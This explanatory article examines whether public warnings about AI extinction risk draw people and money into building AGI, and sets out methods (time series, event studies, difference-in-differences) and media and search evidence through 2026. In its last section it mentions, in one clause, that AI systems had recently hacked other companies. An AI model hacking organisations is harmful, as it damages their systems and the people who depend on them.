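# Do public warnings about AI risk increase investment and interest in AGI?

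## The claim that warnings about AI advertise it

Since 2014, scientists, philosophers, company founders and campaigners have warned in books, speeches, open letters and one-sentence statements that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. Most of them wanted companies and governments to slow down, or at least to take more care. Some critics think the warnings had the opposite effect. They argue that ambitious people who hear that a technology might end the world also learn that it is possible and enormously powerful, and that some of them will want to build it, own it or get it before a rival does. The alleged rise in interest, investment and entry into the field is the awareness effect.

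The warnings supposedly advertise artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, but people use the term loosely. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Ben Landau-Taylor (2025) lists meanings that range from "an effectively omniscient computer" through software that could replace most white-collar workers to "chatbots which usually don't hallucinate". An investor who hopes to own an omniscient computer is responding to a different claim from one who hopes to sell office software.

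Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The Conversation's June 2023 article *Let's focus on AI's tangible risks* uses a stricter definition that covers all tasks, and adds that people could no more understand such a system than an ant understands people. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. In this claim, a warning is a public statement that advanced AI could cause catastrophe, so even an alarming report on biased loan software does not count.

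### From a warning to an earlier AGI

Proponents tend to put the claim in a sentence. Spelled out, it has four links:

1. A warning gains attention.
2. Some hearers conclude that AGI is feasible and would be very powerful.
3. A few of those hearers found companies, invest in them or start state programmes.
4. AGI arrives sooner than it would have if nobody had given the warning.

A warning doesn't advertise AI to people who ignore it. In July 2017 Elon Musk, who was then funding the AI company OpenAI, urged a room full of US governors to regulate AI before it was too late. Longview Investigations' *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence*, a newsletter that accompanies a podcast on AI, uses the scene to argue that the people most worried about AI became the ones accelerating it. But it also puts part of the blame on "our own boundless capacity to ignore".

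People may also pay attention to a warning and draw a different conclusion. After Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, warned of its dangers in May 2023, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, told readers to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to look at the harm AI was already doing. Anyone they persuaded would have been less impressed with AGI than before.

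Someone who believes in AGI may build it out of ambition alone, but there are other motives. In 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman called superintelligence "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." New Humanist, which quotes the line, describes a pattern among AI leaders, who have faith that their own superintelligence will save humanity and are certain that their rivals' will destroy it. For someone who reasons this way, the danger is itself the reason to build, which connects the warning to the company much more closely than publicity would.

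The hardest part of the claim to establish is that new companies make AGI arrive earlier. A company inspired by a warning does not speed up AGI if someone else would have founded a similar one a few months later.

On the other hand, warnings would not need to win over many people to increase investment in AGI. Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of the foundation Open Philanthropy, outlined a similar calculation in a 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing*. Suppose that one in every 1,000 people who start to think about humanity's vast future decides to end it, and that ending it is 1,000 times easier than protecting it. That one person would slightly outweigh the other 999 even if they all worked on protection, which most people who hear a warning do not. Berger was describing saboteurs, but the same reasoning applies to anyone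 whose single decision matters more than the worries of a thousand readers, and a founder with a few billion dollars might well be such a person.

### Three versions and their proponents

Berger then reported the opinion of a friend, the quantum physicist Michael Nielsen. Nielsen had tweeted that concern about extinction from AI among effective altruists (a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good) had helped to cause the creation of OpenAI and of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, and had sped up AI progress overall. He counted this among the movement's biggest effects. Berger said he had not seen the movement grapple with this possibility, but he did not claim that Nielsen was right or that the acceleration was clearly bad.

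In this accidental version of the claim, sincere warnings from outsiders drew the builders in. The exchange is weak evidence because it is one man's account of another man's tweet. Still, Berger had no obvious motive to spread the story, since his own foundation had directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, as Landau-Taylor notes.

Landau-Taylor makes the same accusation at length and without Berger's caution. In a January 2025 essay in *Palladium* magazine, he argues that "AI doomers" (a label he concedes their opponents coined) inspired OpenAI and other leading laboratories by spreading the belief that superintelligent AI is "achievable and supremely powerful". He likens them to environmentalists whose opposition to nuclear power got coal plants built. He mostly doesn't share their fears, and he sees no reason to expect superintelligence soon.

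His evidence supports the claim less than it appears to, because much of it concerns money and recruitment: early investments in DeepMind by donors to the same cause, the grant to OpenAI, and the invitations to laboratory leaders to recruit at effective altruism conferences from 2015. All of these could have sped up AI even if nobody had published a warning. The founders' own statements about what inspired them bear more directly on the claim.

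Another accusation is that warnings from people inside the AI industry may help to sell their products. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, argues that the spectre of AI as an all-powerful machine benefits technology firms because "it encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". It also complains that doomsday talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

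Part of the suspicion that warnings are advertising comes from a mismatch between what AI executives say and what they do. In May 2023, a day after AI executives signed a statement on extinction, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) asked whether the signatories believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out. If so, it argued, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to national governments. That is a fair question about sincerity, but it does not settle whether danger works as a sales pitch, because a warning can succeed or fail at selling a product whether or not it is sincere.

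In his 2026 essay *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus mixes the two accusations. He blames outsiders, "nominally independent" of the big companies, for giving those companies free publicity. He objects mainly to the prediction that AGI is near, rather than to warnings in general, because he thinks that prediction oversold large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. He also wants more work on safety. The publicity argument does not depend on his low opinion of the technology, because an advertisement can work whether or not the product is good.

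The remaining version of the claim concerns governments. Nature holds that the image of an all-powerful machine "fuels competition between nations". Landau-Taylor predicts that if campaigners convince the US government that AI is the key to humanity's future and too dangerous to leave to private companies, it will drive research for military purposes rather than regulate AI to a halt. He says it has done this with every powerful new technology for a hundred years, a sweeping generalisation for which he offers little argument.

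Marcus thinks something of the kind has since happened. He says Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, resisted the use of its AI for mass surveillance and for autonomous drones with no human in the loop, and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, turned to OpenAI instead. Marcus suggests Hegseth was so aggressive "perhaps in part because of the hype", and quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says that the doomers' claims "whet Hegseth's appetite". The episode doesn't support a much stronger claim, since a defence secretary can see for himself what an LLM does and has his own reasons to want one without conditions.

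Within a month of the *Nature* editorial, the philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly had written a reply, *Nature and the Machines* (2023). They note that existential risk had recently been under discussion in the White House and 10 Downing Street, and they disagree with critics who want to set the question aside. Many of the people giving warnings had hoped for attention from governments. Under the racing version of the claim, that attention is a danger, so whether it counts as a success or a disaster depends on what the governments do next.

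### Attention hazard

The general idea predates these disputes. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". One kind is the attention hazard, in which drawing attention to especially potent ideas or data increases risk, even when they are already public.

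An adversary has countless ways to do harm and has to find out which would work best. Defenders who concentrate their discussion on their own worst weakness do much of that searching for him. In Bostrom's example of germ warfare, if a country's public debate dwells on how to defend against viral attacks, an adversary may infer that viruses are more promising than conventional explosives. Trying to suppress the discussion can make matters worse, since an adversary who notices the attempt will suspect that the idea is valuable.

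Bostrom applied this idea to his own field, writing that efforts to contemplate existential risk might "do more harm than good", though "one likes to believe" that on balance they reduce the risks. He gave no argument that they do. Three years later he published *Superintelligence*, which Landau-Taylor names as one of the fuller statements of the case for alarm.

Bostrom's concept of an information hazard does not fit the awareness effect perfectly. It covers only true information, so if Marcus is right that the warnings exaggerate, they fall outside the definition. The founders of AI companies are also not adversaries looking for ways to do harm, although an information hazard can cause harm that nobody intends. Bostrom also describes the idea hazard, in which a general idea creates a risk even without a detailed specification. He adds that merely demonstrating that something is possible,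 such as a nuclear bomb, sometimes makes others likelier to succeed in copying it. A capability release, meaning the public launch of a stronger AI system such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, provides such a demonstration. Founders and investors therefore learn much the same thing from a release as from a warning, and the release also gives them proof.

### The 2013 strategy conversation

If a philosopher had published the worry by 2011, the people planning the campaign might have discussed it. One record of their thinking survives from 27 October 2013, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on the safety of future AI, debated its strategy with three guests. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known researcher, and Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, spoke for the institute. The guests were Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, Jacob Steinhardt,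 then a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics. MIRI (2014) published an edited transcript with a summary of twelve disagreements, none of which is about whether warnings attract people to build AI.

The transcript comes closer to this claim. Amodei recalled Yudkowsky's view that efforts to make science more honest might be bad, because they would speed up AI relative to the work of making it safe. Yudkowsky thought that case was harder to make for scientific debates in particular, but admitted to mixed feelings about news of academic growth. Muehlhauser said safety research might have to stay partly secret because "you can use FAI knowledge to build AGI and somebody will do that" ("FAI" means friendly, or safe, AI). These are worries about research leaking rather than about alarm attracting newcomers.

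Karnofsky asked whether it was too dangerous to work on the problem openly, then hypothesised that people tend to become serious and cooperate once they recognise a technology as dangerous, which is nearly the reverse of the awareness effect. Yudkowsky brought up the physicist Leo Szilard, whose campaign to get nuclear chain reactions taken seriously led to Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt. He offered it as an example of a president listening, and doubted that a letter would work as well today. The conversation moved on to asteroids and space debris without anyone mentioning that Szilard's warning had helped start the American bomb programme.

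An omission from this document proves little, because MIRI paraphrased the conversation and kept some of its content private. Landau-Taylor says that in 2013 he raised the objection with a couple of the movement's leaders, including the head of MIRI. By his account, both already knew the "arms race" argument and agreed that inspiring development was entirely plausible, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh it. This is a critic's recollection, published more than eleven years later, but Bostrom's paper makes it easy to believe that the idea was in circulation. Landau-Taylor also admits that he wrongly expected a sprint against foreign projects, like the Space Race, when in fact American companies competed with each other for profit.

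### Dates of warnings and releases

Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* dates the recent boom in generative AI to around the public release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The extinction statement followed six months later, and more than 100 AI professors signed it, according to *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023). The table lists the best-known warnings alongside the main capability releases.

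| Year | Warnings | Capability releases |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | July: Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. December: Stephen Hawking tells the BBC that full AI could end the human race | – |
| 2015 | January: open letter on AI safety from the Future of Life Institute. February: Altman calls superintelligence the greatest threat to humanity | – |
| 2016 | – | March: DeepMind's AlphaGo beats the Go champion Lee Sedol |
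| 2017 | July: Musk addresses US governors | – |
| 2020 | – | June: OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| 2022 | – | 30 November: ChatGPT |
| 2023 | 22 March: open letter calling for a six-month halt. 1 May: Hinton's warning on leaving Google. 30 May: extinction statement | 14 March: OpenAI's GPT-4 |
| 2024 | 4 June: open letter from current and former staff of AI companies | 12 September: OpenAI's o1 |
| 2025 | 3 April: the scenario *AI 2027*. 16 September: the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. 22 October: statement calling for a ban on superintelligence | 20 January: DeepSeek's R1. 7 August: OpenAI's GPT-5 |
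| 2026 | January: Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* | February: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 |

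## How an effect of warnings could be told apart from other causes

GPT-4 came out eight days before the open letter of March 2023. If investment in AGI rose that spring, the cause could have been the model, the letter, both, or neither.

A warning raises investment if investment is higher than it would have been without the warning. Nobody can observe that counterfactual, so researchers have to estimate it, usually from investment figures before the warning or from a similar group that the warning did not reach.

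### Why money and alarm rise together

A confounder affects investment or interest in AGI around the time of a warning, so its effect can be mistaken for the warning's. The release of a more capable AI system is an obvious candidate. An impressive new chatbot gives investors a reason to invest and worried scientists a reason to speak up, so investment and warnings would rise together even if no investor read a warning.

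In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reply to the charge in *Nature* that talk of extinction encourages investment. They say there is no evidence that it has, and offer a simpler explanation, which is that ChatGPT increased interest and investment in generative AI, and the faster development then led to more concern. They don't test this explanation, and even if it is correct, warnings may also have increased interest and investment. Risto Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter.

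Warnings and investment can rise together through reverse causation, in which rising investment or capability produces the warnings. The 2023 letter is a clear case, because its central request was for a pause in training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" (quoted in *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch*, 2025), and nobody would have written that without GPT-4. A chart showing warnings and investment rising together over ten years would therefore be very weak evidence about which caused the other.

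If investment was already rising before a warning, the warning cannot have caused the rise. A warning that came first may not have caused it either, because people who work in AI laboratories see new systems months before the public does, and some of them might warn about a system that would have attracted investors anyway.

Researchers can also reach a false conclusion if they choose which warnings to study after they have seen the outcome. There have been so many warnings since 2014 that anyone who notices a jump in investment can find one shortly before it.

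Brogly and McElroy (2025), in *Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?*, show how easily a change that follows an event can be mistaken for an effect of it. They measured 175 features of language, such as how often adjectives occur, in 451 million headlines and links from news sites, and tested whether the trend in each feature changed after the launch of ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot. They then ran the same test with the release dates of earlier models, including DeepMind's Gopher, which as far as they knew was never available to the public. For 91 features, the trend changed after ChatGPT or Copilot but also after at least one of the earlier models, which are very unlikely to have affected headlines worldwide. Only 13 features changed after ChatGPT or Copilot and not after any of the earlier models.

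Chance alone would not produce 91 such cases. A likelier cause is autocorrelation, the tendency of values on neighbouring days to be similar, which makes ordinary drift look like a real change. Brogly and McElroy chose not to correct for it because they had hundreds of regressions to run. Anyone who tests the date of a warning should run the same test on dates without warnings, and should choose the warnings before looking at the investment figures.

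### A change in level or in trend

Brogly and McElroy's method, the interrupted time series, is a regression that tests whether the level or trend of a series changed at a known date. It takes the old trend, continued, as the counterfactual. The standard equation is:

Y = b0 + b1·t + b2·D + b3·(t − T)·D + error

- Y is the outcome, for example the money invested in AGI companies in a given month.
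- t is the time in months since the data began.
- T is the month of the warning, counted in the same way.
- D is 0 before the warning and 1 afterwards.
- b0 is the level at the start.
- b1 is the monthly trend before the warning.
- b2 is the sudden jump (or fall) at the warning.
- b3 is the change in the monthly trend after the warning.
- The error is whatever else moved Y that month.

If the old trend had continued without the warning, investment in month t would have been b0 + b1·t. The estimated effect in any month after the warning is therefore b2 + b3·(t − T).

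It is easy to write t where the equation needs (t − T). *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, a tutorial by Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), originally did so. Suppose a warning comes in month 36 and investment then grows by an extra $1 million a month, with no sudden jump. The original equation would fit those figures with a b2 of −36, and a careless reader would report that the warning had immediately cut investment by $36 million. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) replaced the original equation with the one above in a corrigendum.

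Lopez Bernal and colleagues use the example of Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. Hospital admissions for heart attacks and other acute coronary events fell by about 11%. The researchers who first studied the ban had assumed a sudden drop with no delay, because earlier evidence suggested that the acute danger from smoke passes quickly. Lopez Bernal and colleagues insist on choosing the shape of the effect in advance, because trying several shapes on the data makes it more likely that one will fit by chance.

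Lopez Bernal and colleagues add that lung cancer would have been a worse outcome to study than heart attacks, because it appears after a long and variable delay. The delay between a warning and the founding of an AI company can also be long and variable. Someone who read *Superintelligence* in 2014 might have started a company in 2015 or in 2021, so a regression would not find a jump at the date of publication. Lopez Bernal and colleagues suggest using an intermediate outcome when the delay is long, such as the number of people who smoke. For warnings, that might be online searches or applications for AI jobs. These would respond sooner, but a rise in them would be only weak evidence that warnings bring AGI closer.

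The more serious problem is that b2 and b3 also include the effects of anything else that happened at T, which might have been a new blood test for heart damage in the Italian case and might be the release of GPT-4 in the case of AI warnings.

### A launch and a warning in the same quarter

In this invented example, investors send AGI companies 100 enquiries a day, or 9,000 in a 90-day quarter. In the next quarter, a company launches a remarkable product on day 11, and a group of scientists warns of extinction on day 51. Enquiries for that quarter rise to 13,000. The table shows three ways they could have reached that total.

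| Invented daily enquiries | Only the launch matters | Only the warning matters | The launch attracts, the warning deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Days 11–50 (after the launch) | 150 | 100 | 175 |
| Days 51–90 (after the warning) | 150 | 200 | 125 |
| Total for the quarter | 13,000 | 13,000 | 13,000 |

Someone who has only the quarterly totals of 9,000 and 13,000 can't tell which column is right. A more sophisticated regression wouldn't help, because the variables for the launch and the warning would both be 0 in every earlier quarter and 1 in this one. Any pair of effects that adds up to the extra 4,000 enquiries would fit the data equally well, including 6,000 for the launch and minus 2,000 for the warning, as in the last column.

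The three histories look different in daily figures. The regression can include one jump on day 11 and another on day 51, and the 40 days between them show the effect of the launch alone.

But that works only if people respond quickly. If investors had needed 40 days to try out the new product before enquiring, the launch alone would have produced exactly the figures in the "only the warning matters" column. Delays are a bigger problem with investment than with enquiries, because investors negotiate for weeks or months and the announcement may come long after the decision. The timing of the warning also matters, since daily data would have been almost as useless as quarterly data if the warning had come on day 12.

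### Daily share prices

Share prices are among the few financial figures that change every day, which makes the event study an attractive method. It compares price movements around an event with those that the wider market would lead one to expect. The difference is the abnormal return, the part of a share's price change that general market movement does not explain. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, gives the usual formula:

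AR(i,t) = R(i,t) − [α(i) + β(i)·Rm(t)]

- AR(i,t) is the abnormal return of share i on day t.
- R(i,t) is the share's actual return that day.
- Rm(t) is the return of the whole market, for which researchers use a broad index such as the S&P 500.
- β(i) measures how strongly the share normally moves with the market.
- α(i) is the share's usual return on a day when the market stands still.

The part in square brackets is the counterfactual. Researchers estimate α and β from an earlier period, for instance the 120 trading days before the event window, and leave out the days around the event so that the event does not affect the estimate. If a share with an α of zero and a β of 1.5 rises by 2.5% on the day of a warning, and the market rises by 1%, the share's abnormal return is 1%. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

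A single event is seldom enough to show whether warnings have an effect. By MacKinlay's calculations, if an event moves one share by 2%, and the share's abnormal returns typically vary by 2%, a standard test has only a 17% chance of detecting the effect. Detection is more likely with more shares and shorter intervals. With 50 shares and a true effect of 1%, the chance is 94% with daily data, 35% with weekly data and 12% with monthly data.

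Those figures assume that the shares' abnormal returns are independent, as they might be if 50 companies announced earnings on 50 different days. But an open letter about AGI reaches every AI company on the same day, and their shares tend to move together, so a researcher would learn more by studying many warnings than by studying many companies.

A warning can also be hard to date. *Event study methods in corporate governance studies* (Ekkayokkaya et al., 2023) defines the event date as the day the market first learns the news. There may be no such day for a book with months of advance publicity, or for a letter that hundreds of people see before it is published. MacKinlay reports that event studies have been less useful for changes in regulation, because politicians debate them for so long that prices adjust gradually.

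Even a clear abnormal return shows only how a price moved relative to a benchmark, and according to the textbook chapter *Event Studies*, treating it as a causal effect requires further assumptions. If AI shares rose after a statement on extinction, investors might have become more convinced that AGI was possible, but they might also have expected new regulations to keep out smaller rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares in 2023, so a study of that year would have to rely on companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia, which earn money from many other things.

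*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) improves on the basic design by comparing shares that tend to rise when AI use grows quickly with shares that do not. Over five days around the release of new models, the gap in returns between the two groups was wider for releases by leading AI companies than for others. A researcher could make the same comparison around warnings and see whether the same gap opened.

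### Which companies or countries to compare

Comparing how two groups change over time is the idea behind difference-in-differences. With A for the group exposed to the warning and B for the comparison group:

Effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

In the lecture *Introduction to Difference-in-Differences*, Sant'Anna (2026) illustrates the method with four workers. Two take a training course, and their average wage rises from 19 to 25.5. The other two don't, and their average wage rises from 29 to 31. The trained workers gained 6.5 and the others gained 2, so the estimated effect of training is a gain of 4.5. Comparing only the final wages would suggest that training lowers wages by 5.5.

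This is correct only if the trained workers would also have gained 2 without the course. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2023) sets out two more assumptions, that nobody responds to the event in advance and that the event does not affect the comparison group.

One could compare changes in investment in AGI laboratories with changes in investment in other AI firms, such as those that make software for reading medical scans. This would remove the effect of anything that influences all AI firms equally, such as a change in interest rates. It would not remove the effect of ChatGPT, which made chatbot companies look like good investments far more than it did medical AI companies. Money that moves between the groups would also distort the result. If a warning led investors to move $100 million from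 medical AI to AGI, the comparison would show an effect of $200 million, although total investment in AI had not changed.

It is more promising to compare countries where a warning received heavy coverage with countries where it received little. A product such as ChatGPT reaches many countries at once, so its release is less likely to explain a difference between them. But newspapers probably write more about AI in countries with large AI industries, and those countries may also respond more strongly to a new product. Investors can also send money abroad. If a German reads a warning in *Der Spiegel* and invests in a Californian company, investment rises in the United States rather than in Germany, where the warning was read.

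Researchers often test for parallel trends by checking whether the groups moved together before the event. Roth and colleagues warn that this test often lacks the statistical power to detect a difference that matters, and that standard methods can work poorly when only a few groups received the treatment. They describe a more cautious approach, which is to assume that the groups might have diverged after the event by as much as they ever did before it, and check whether the result still holds.

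Researchers also have to decide how to weight groups when averaging effects, a choice covered in Baker, Callaway and colleagues' guide, *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026). Sant'Anna uses an example from their work on US states that extended public health insurance in 2014. When every county counts equally, the estimated effect is 0.1 more deaths per 100,000 people, and when counties are weighted by population, it is 2.6 fewer. Neither estimate is statistically significant. The first is the effect for the average county, and the second is the effect for the average person. The choice of weights could matter even more for AGI investment. If a warning had no effect on 99 companies and brought $5 billion to the hundredth, it would barely change the number of companies with new funding but would add $5 billion to the total invested.

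### Four questions for founders' testimony

The awareness effect might depend on a handful of people, and if a warning persuaded one future founder and nobody else, no regression would find it. The founder might simply say so, however. Four questions help to judge how much such a statement is worth:

1. When did the founder say it? An email from the month when the company began is better evidence than an interview ten years later, by which time the founder has told the story often and knows how it turned out.
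2. How specific is it? "I had been worried about AI for years" could describe almost anyone in the field. "I read this book in August and resigned in September" gives a historian something to check.
3. Does the speaker gain by it? A founder who claims to have started a company out of fear for humanity may find it easier to recruit idealists and reassure regulators. An admission that embarrasses the speaker deserves more trust.
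4. Does it say what would have happened otherwise? A founder may sincerely credit a book and yet have been planning to start an AI company anyway.

Altman's 2015 remark that superintelligence was the greatest threat to humanity does well on the first question, since he made it before OpenAI existed, but badly on the last, since he could have believed this and still had other reasons to build AI. Most people don't know what they would have done in other circumstances, so even a frank answer to the fourth question is partly a guess. Such an answer also covers only the founder's own choices. The founder is in no special position to know whether somebody else would have started a similar company.

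### What each explanation predicts

The rival explanations make different predictions, most clearly for warnings and releases that did not coincide.

| Explanation | After a warning with no release nearby | After a release with no warning nearby | Founders' early records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings attract builders and money | Interest and investment rise, most among people who met the warning | Investment may rise, but less than when a warning comes too | They name particular warnings as reasons to start |
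| Releases cause both investment and alarm | Little changes | Investment rises fully, and new warnings follow | They mention demonstrations, research results or customers |
| Rising investment produces the warnings | Investment continues on its earlier trend | Warnings follow as money pours in | Their plans predate the warnings |
| Warnings deter builders and money | Interest or investment falls below trend | Investment rises more than when a warning comes too | They describe delays, changed plans or projects they dropped |

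More than one row of the table could be true at once, and few dates help separate them. The most useful cases are those where a warning and a major release didn't coincide. Hawking's warning and the first open letter came in a stretch of 2014 and 2015 without a major release, while AlphaGo in 2016 and GPT-3 in 2020 arrived without a famous warning around the same time. But the AGI industry was so small in 2014 that one or two deals could have made a warning seem to have a large effect or none.

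Warnings might also increase interest or investment in AGI only among people who have already seen a machine do something astonishing. In that case, the 2014 warnings would have had little effect and the 2023 warnings might have had a large one. The effect would be largest just after a release, when it is hardest to separate from the effect of the release. An experiment could separate them by taking people who already know what a chatbot can do, showing a warning to a random subset, and comparing them with the rest.

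## What warnings do to public attention and to the people who hear them

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Hawking's BBC interview and the Future of Life Institute's first open letter all came between July 2014 and January 2015, before AlphaGo, GPT-3 or ChatGPT. Newspapers from that period are therefore a good place to check whether warnings can draw attention to AI without a prominent AI release.

People who worried about AI thought that others were listening. Bill Gates and Musk recommended Bostrom's book, and MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) said Bostrom's concerns had "sparked a busy public discussion". The public often heard a more frightening message than the one the experts had signed. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) called the January letter "not ominous at all" and complained that journalists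 covered it with shrill headlines and endless quotations from Musk and Hawking, neither of whom did AI research.

### Newspaper coverage before ChatGPT

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) provides the longest record. Fast and Horvitz extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots from more than 3 million *New York Times* articles published from 1986 to 2016. They paid three people to read each paragraph and record the hopes and fears it expressed.

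The share of articles about AI began to climb steeply in late 2009, almost five years before Bostrom's book. By 2016 it was more than four times as high, according to HackerNoon's *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the same research. Fast and Horvitz don't know what started the rise, but they note that it followed a revival of neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting of AI researchers that Horvitz had helped lead at Asilomar, in California. In 2009 the *Times* also reported that computer scientists "impressed and alarmed" by recent advances were debating whether to limit some research, so a technical advance and a warning came close together even then.

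The share of *Times* articles about AI that mentioned a fear of losing control of it more than tripled from its level in the 1980s, and Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 showed a similar trend. But the paid readers found only 231 such mentions in thirty years, and optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout. Readers who became interested in AI through the *Times* had therefore seen many optimistic reasons to be interested.

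*Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) analyzes 399 articles published in five US newspapers between January 2009 and September 2018, with each year sampled in proportion to its coverage of AI. The paper's yearly percentages imply 10 articles from 2014, 24 from 2015, 67 from 2016 and 123 from 2017. Coverage therefore more than doubled in the year after Hawking's interview, then nearly tripled in the year that AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

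Warnings may well have contributed to the first of those increases, but it started from almost nothing, and most of the growth came later. The later coverage was mainly about subjects other than danger. Business was the most common main topic in every year from 2012 except 2015, when science and technology was. Only 34 of the 399 articles were mainly about threats, and journalists who mentioned a threat to human existence rarely went into detail.

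### How to read Google Trends

Newspapers show what editors chose to print. For what the public looked up, people usually turn to Google Trends, whose scores are easy to misread. Google takes a sample of searches, divides those for the chosen term by all searches in the same place and period, and scales the result from 0 to 100. For a single term in monthly data:

Score = 100 × (the term's share of searches that month) / (its share in its peak month)

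If "AI risk" made up 2 in every million searches in May and 8 in every million in June, its peak month, it would score 25 in May and 100 in June. "Weather" also scores 100 in its own peak month, though far more people search for it, so a score of 100 doesn't show how many people are interested.

The choice of search terms matters too. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) measures American interest in AI by combining scores for 20 search terms. It rescales each term first because scores downloaded separately are not directly comparable. The combined index has a correlation of 0.57 with the share of people who told the Pew Research Center that they had heard a lot about AI, but this is based on only three surveys, so it gives the index limited support.

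Google Trends data are least reliable for rare search terms, which include most phrases about AI catastrophe. Google shows very low volumes as zero. It also adds random noise to protect privacy, which can produce spikes in rare terms when nobody has searched for them, and it admits that automated searches occasionally get through its filters. *Reliability of Google Trends* compared downloads of the same Italian data from different days and found that the scores changed enough to alter their correlation with COVID-19 infections. *Digital data analysis in infodemiological studies* recommends downloading the data several times and measuring how well the copies agree.

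These scores can easily mislead someone looking for the effect of a warning. On 5 June 2025, the scores for "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumped. They stayed high for eight weeks, then dropped back to their earlier trend on 2 August. Nobody has given a convincing reason. One guess was a European Commission consultation on rules for high-risk AI, but it opened on 6 June, a day after the jump, and its timetable doesn't fit the sudden drop in August. The abrupt start and stop look more like an automated process or a fault in the data than public curiosity, which tends to fade gradually. A researcher who saw only the June figures could have attributed the jump to *AI 2027*, published two months earlier.

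### The warnings of 2025

*AI 2027* describes how a race between companies might lead to superintelligence within a few years. El Louadi's critique, *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), treats it and Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as the year's main statements of existential risk. That October, more than 1,000 people called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be safe. The signatories included Hinton, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice and Prince Harry (The Decoder, *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*).

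Warnings of this kind seem to have prompted few online searches. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that *AI 2027* got brief media attention, but that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through all the well-known letters and statements since 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides connected with chatbots. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, a 2026 podcast page from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, describes a public that had moved on to using AI for work and planning children's birthday parties.

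Low interest in "AI extinction" is an imperfect test of whether warnings raise interest in AGI, because a person whom a warning had convinced of AI's power might look up AGI or jobs at OpenAI instead. Exploding Topics, a company that tracks rising search terms, estimated in *AI superintelligence* that searches for that phrase had grown by 3,233% to about 2,900, which implies a starting point of fewer than 100. The company says it first picked out the phrase on 20 March 2025, two weeks before *AI 2027* appeared, so interest was probably rising before any of that year's best-known warnings.

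### Jacob Coxon's resignation

A year later, a single post reached far more people. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) reported more than 70 million views the next day, and *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) put the figure above 100 million within days.

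Similar posts had drawn far fewer views than Coxon's. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and complained that safety had taken second place to products, his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days. Lichtenberg at one point describes Coxon's views as "over 100 million accounts", which is wrong because one account can view a post many times.

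The *Wall Street Journal* reporter Amrith Ramkumar gave PBS several reasons why Coxon's warning drew so much attention. The better ones are that senior colleagues at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon and that AI systems had recently hacked other companies. The reason he mentioned first, that Coxon was leaving the industry, is weaker, because Leike had also left his company over safety and Sharma had left his with a warning. Lichtenberg adds that many Americans had turned against data centres earlier in the year and were ready to hear bad news about AI. He also considers an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep encountering it, and which post spreads early depends on chance timing. If luck played a large part, the size of Coxon's audience is a poor basis for predicting how many people the next warning will reach.

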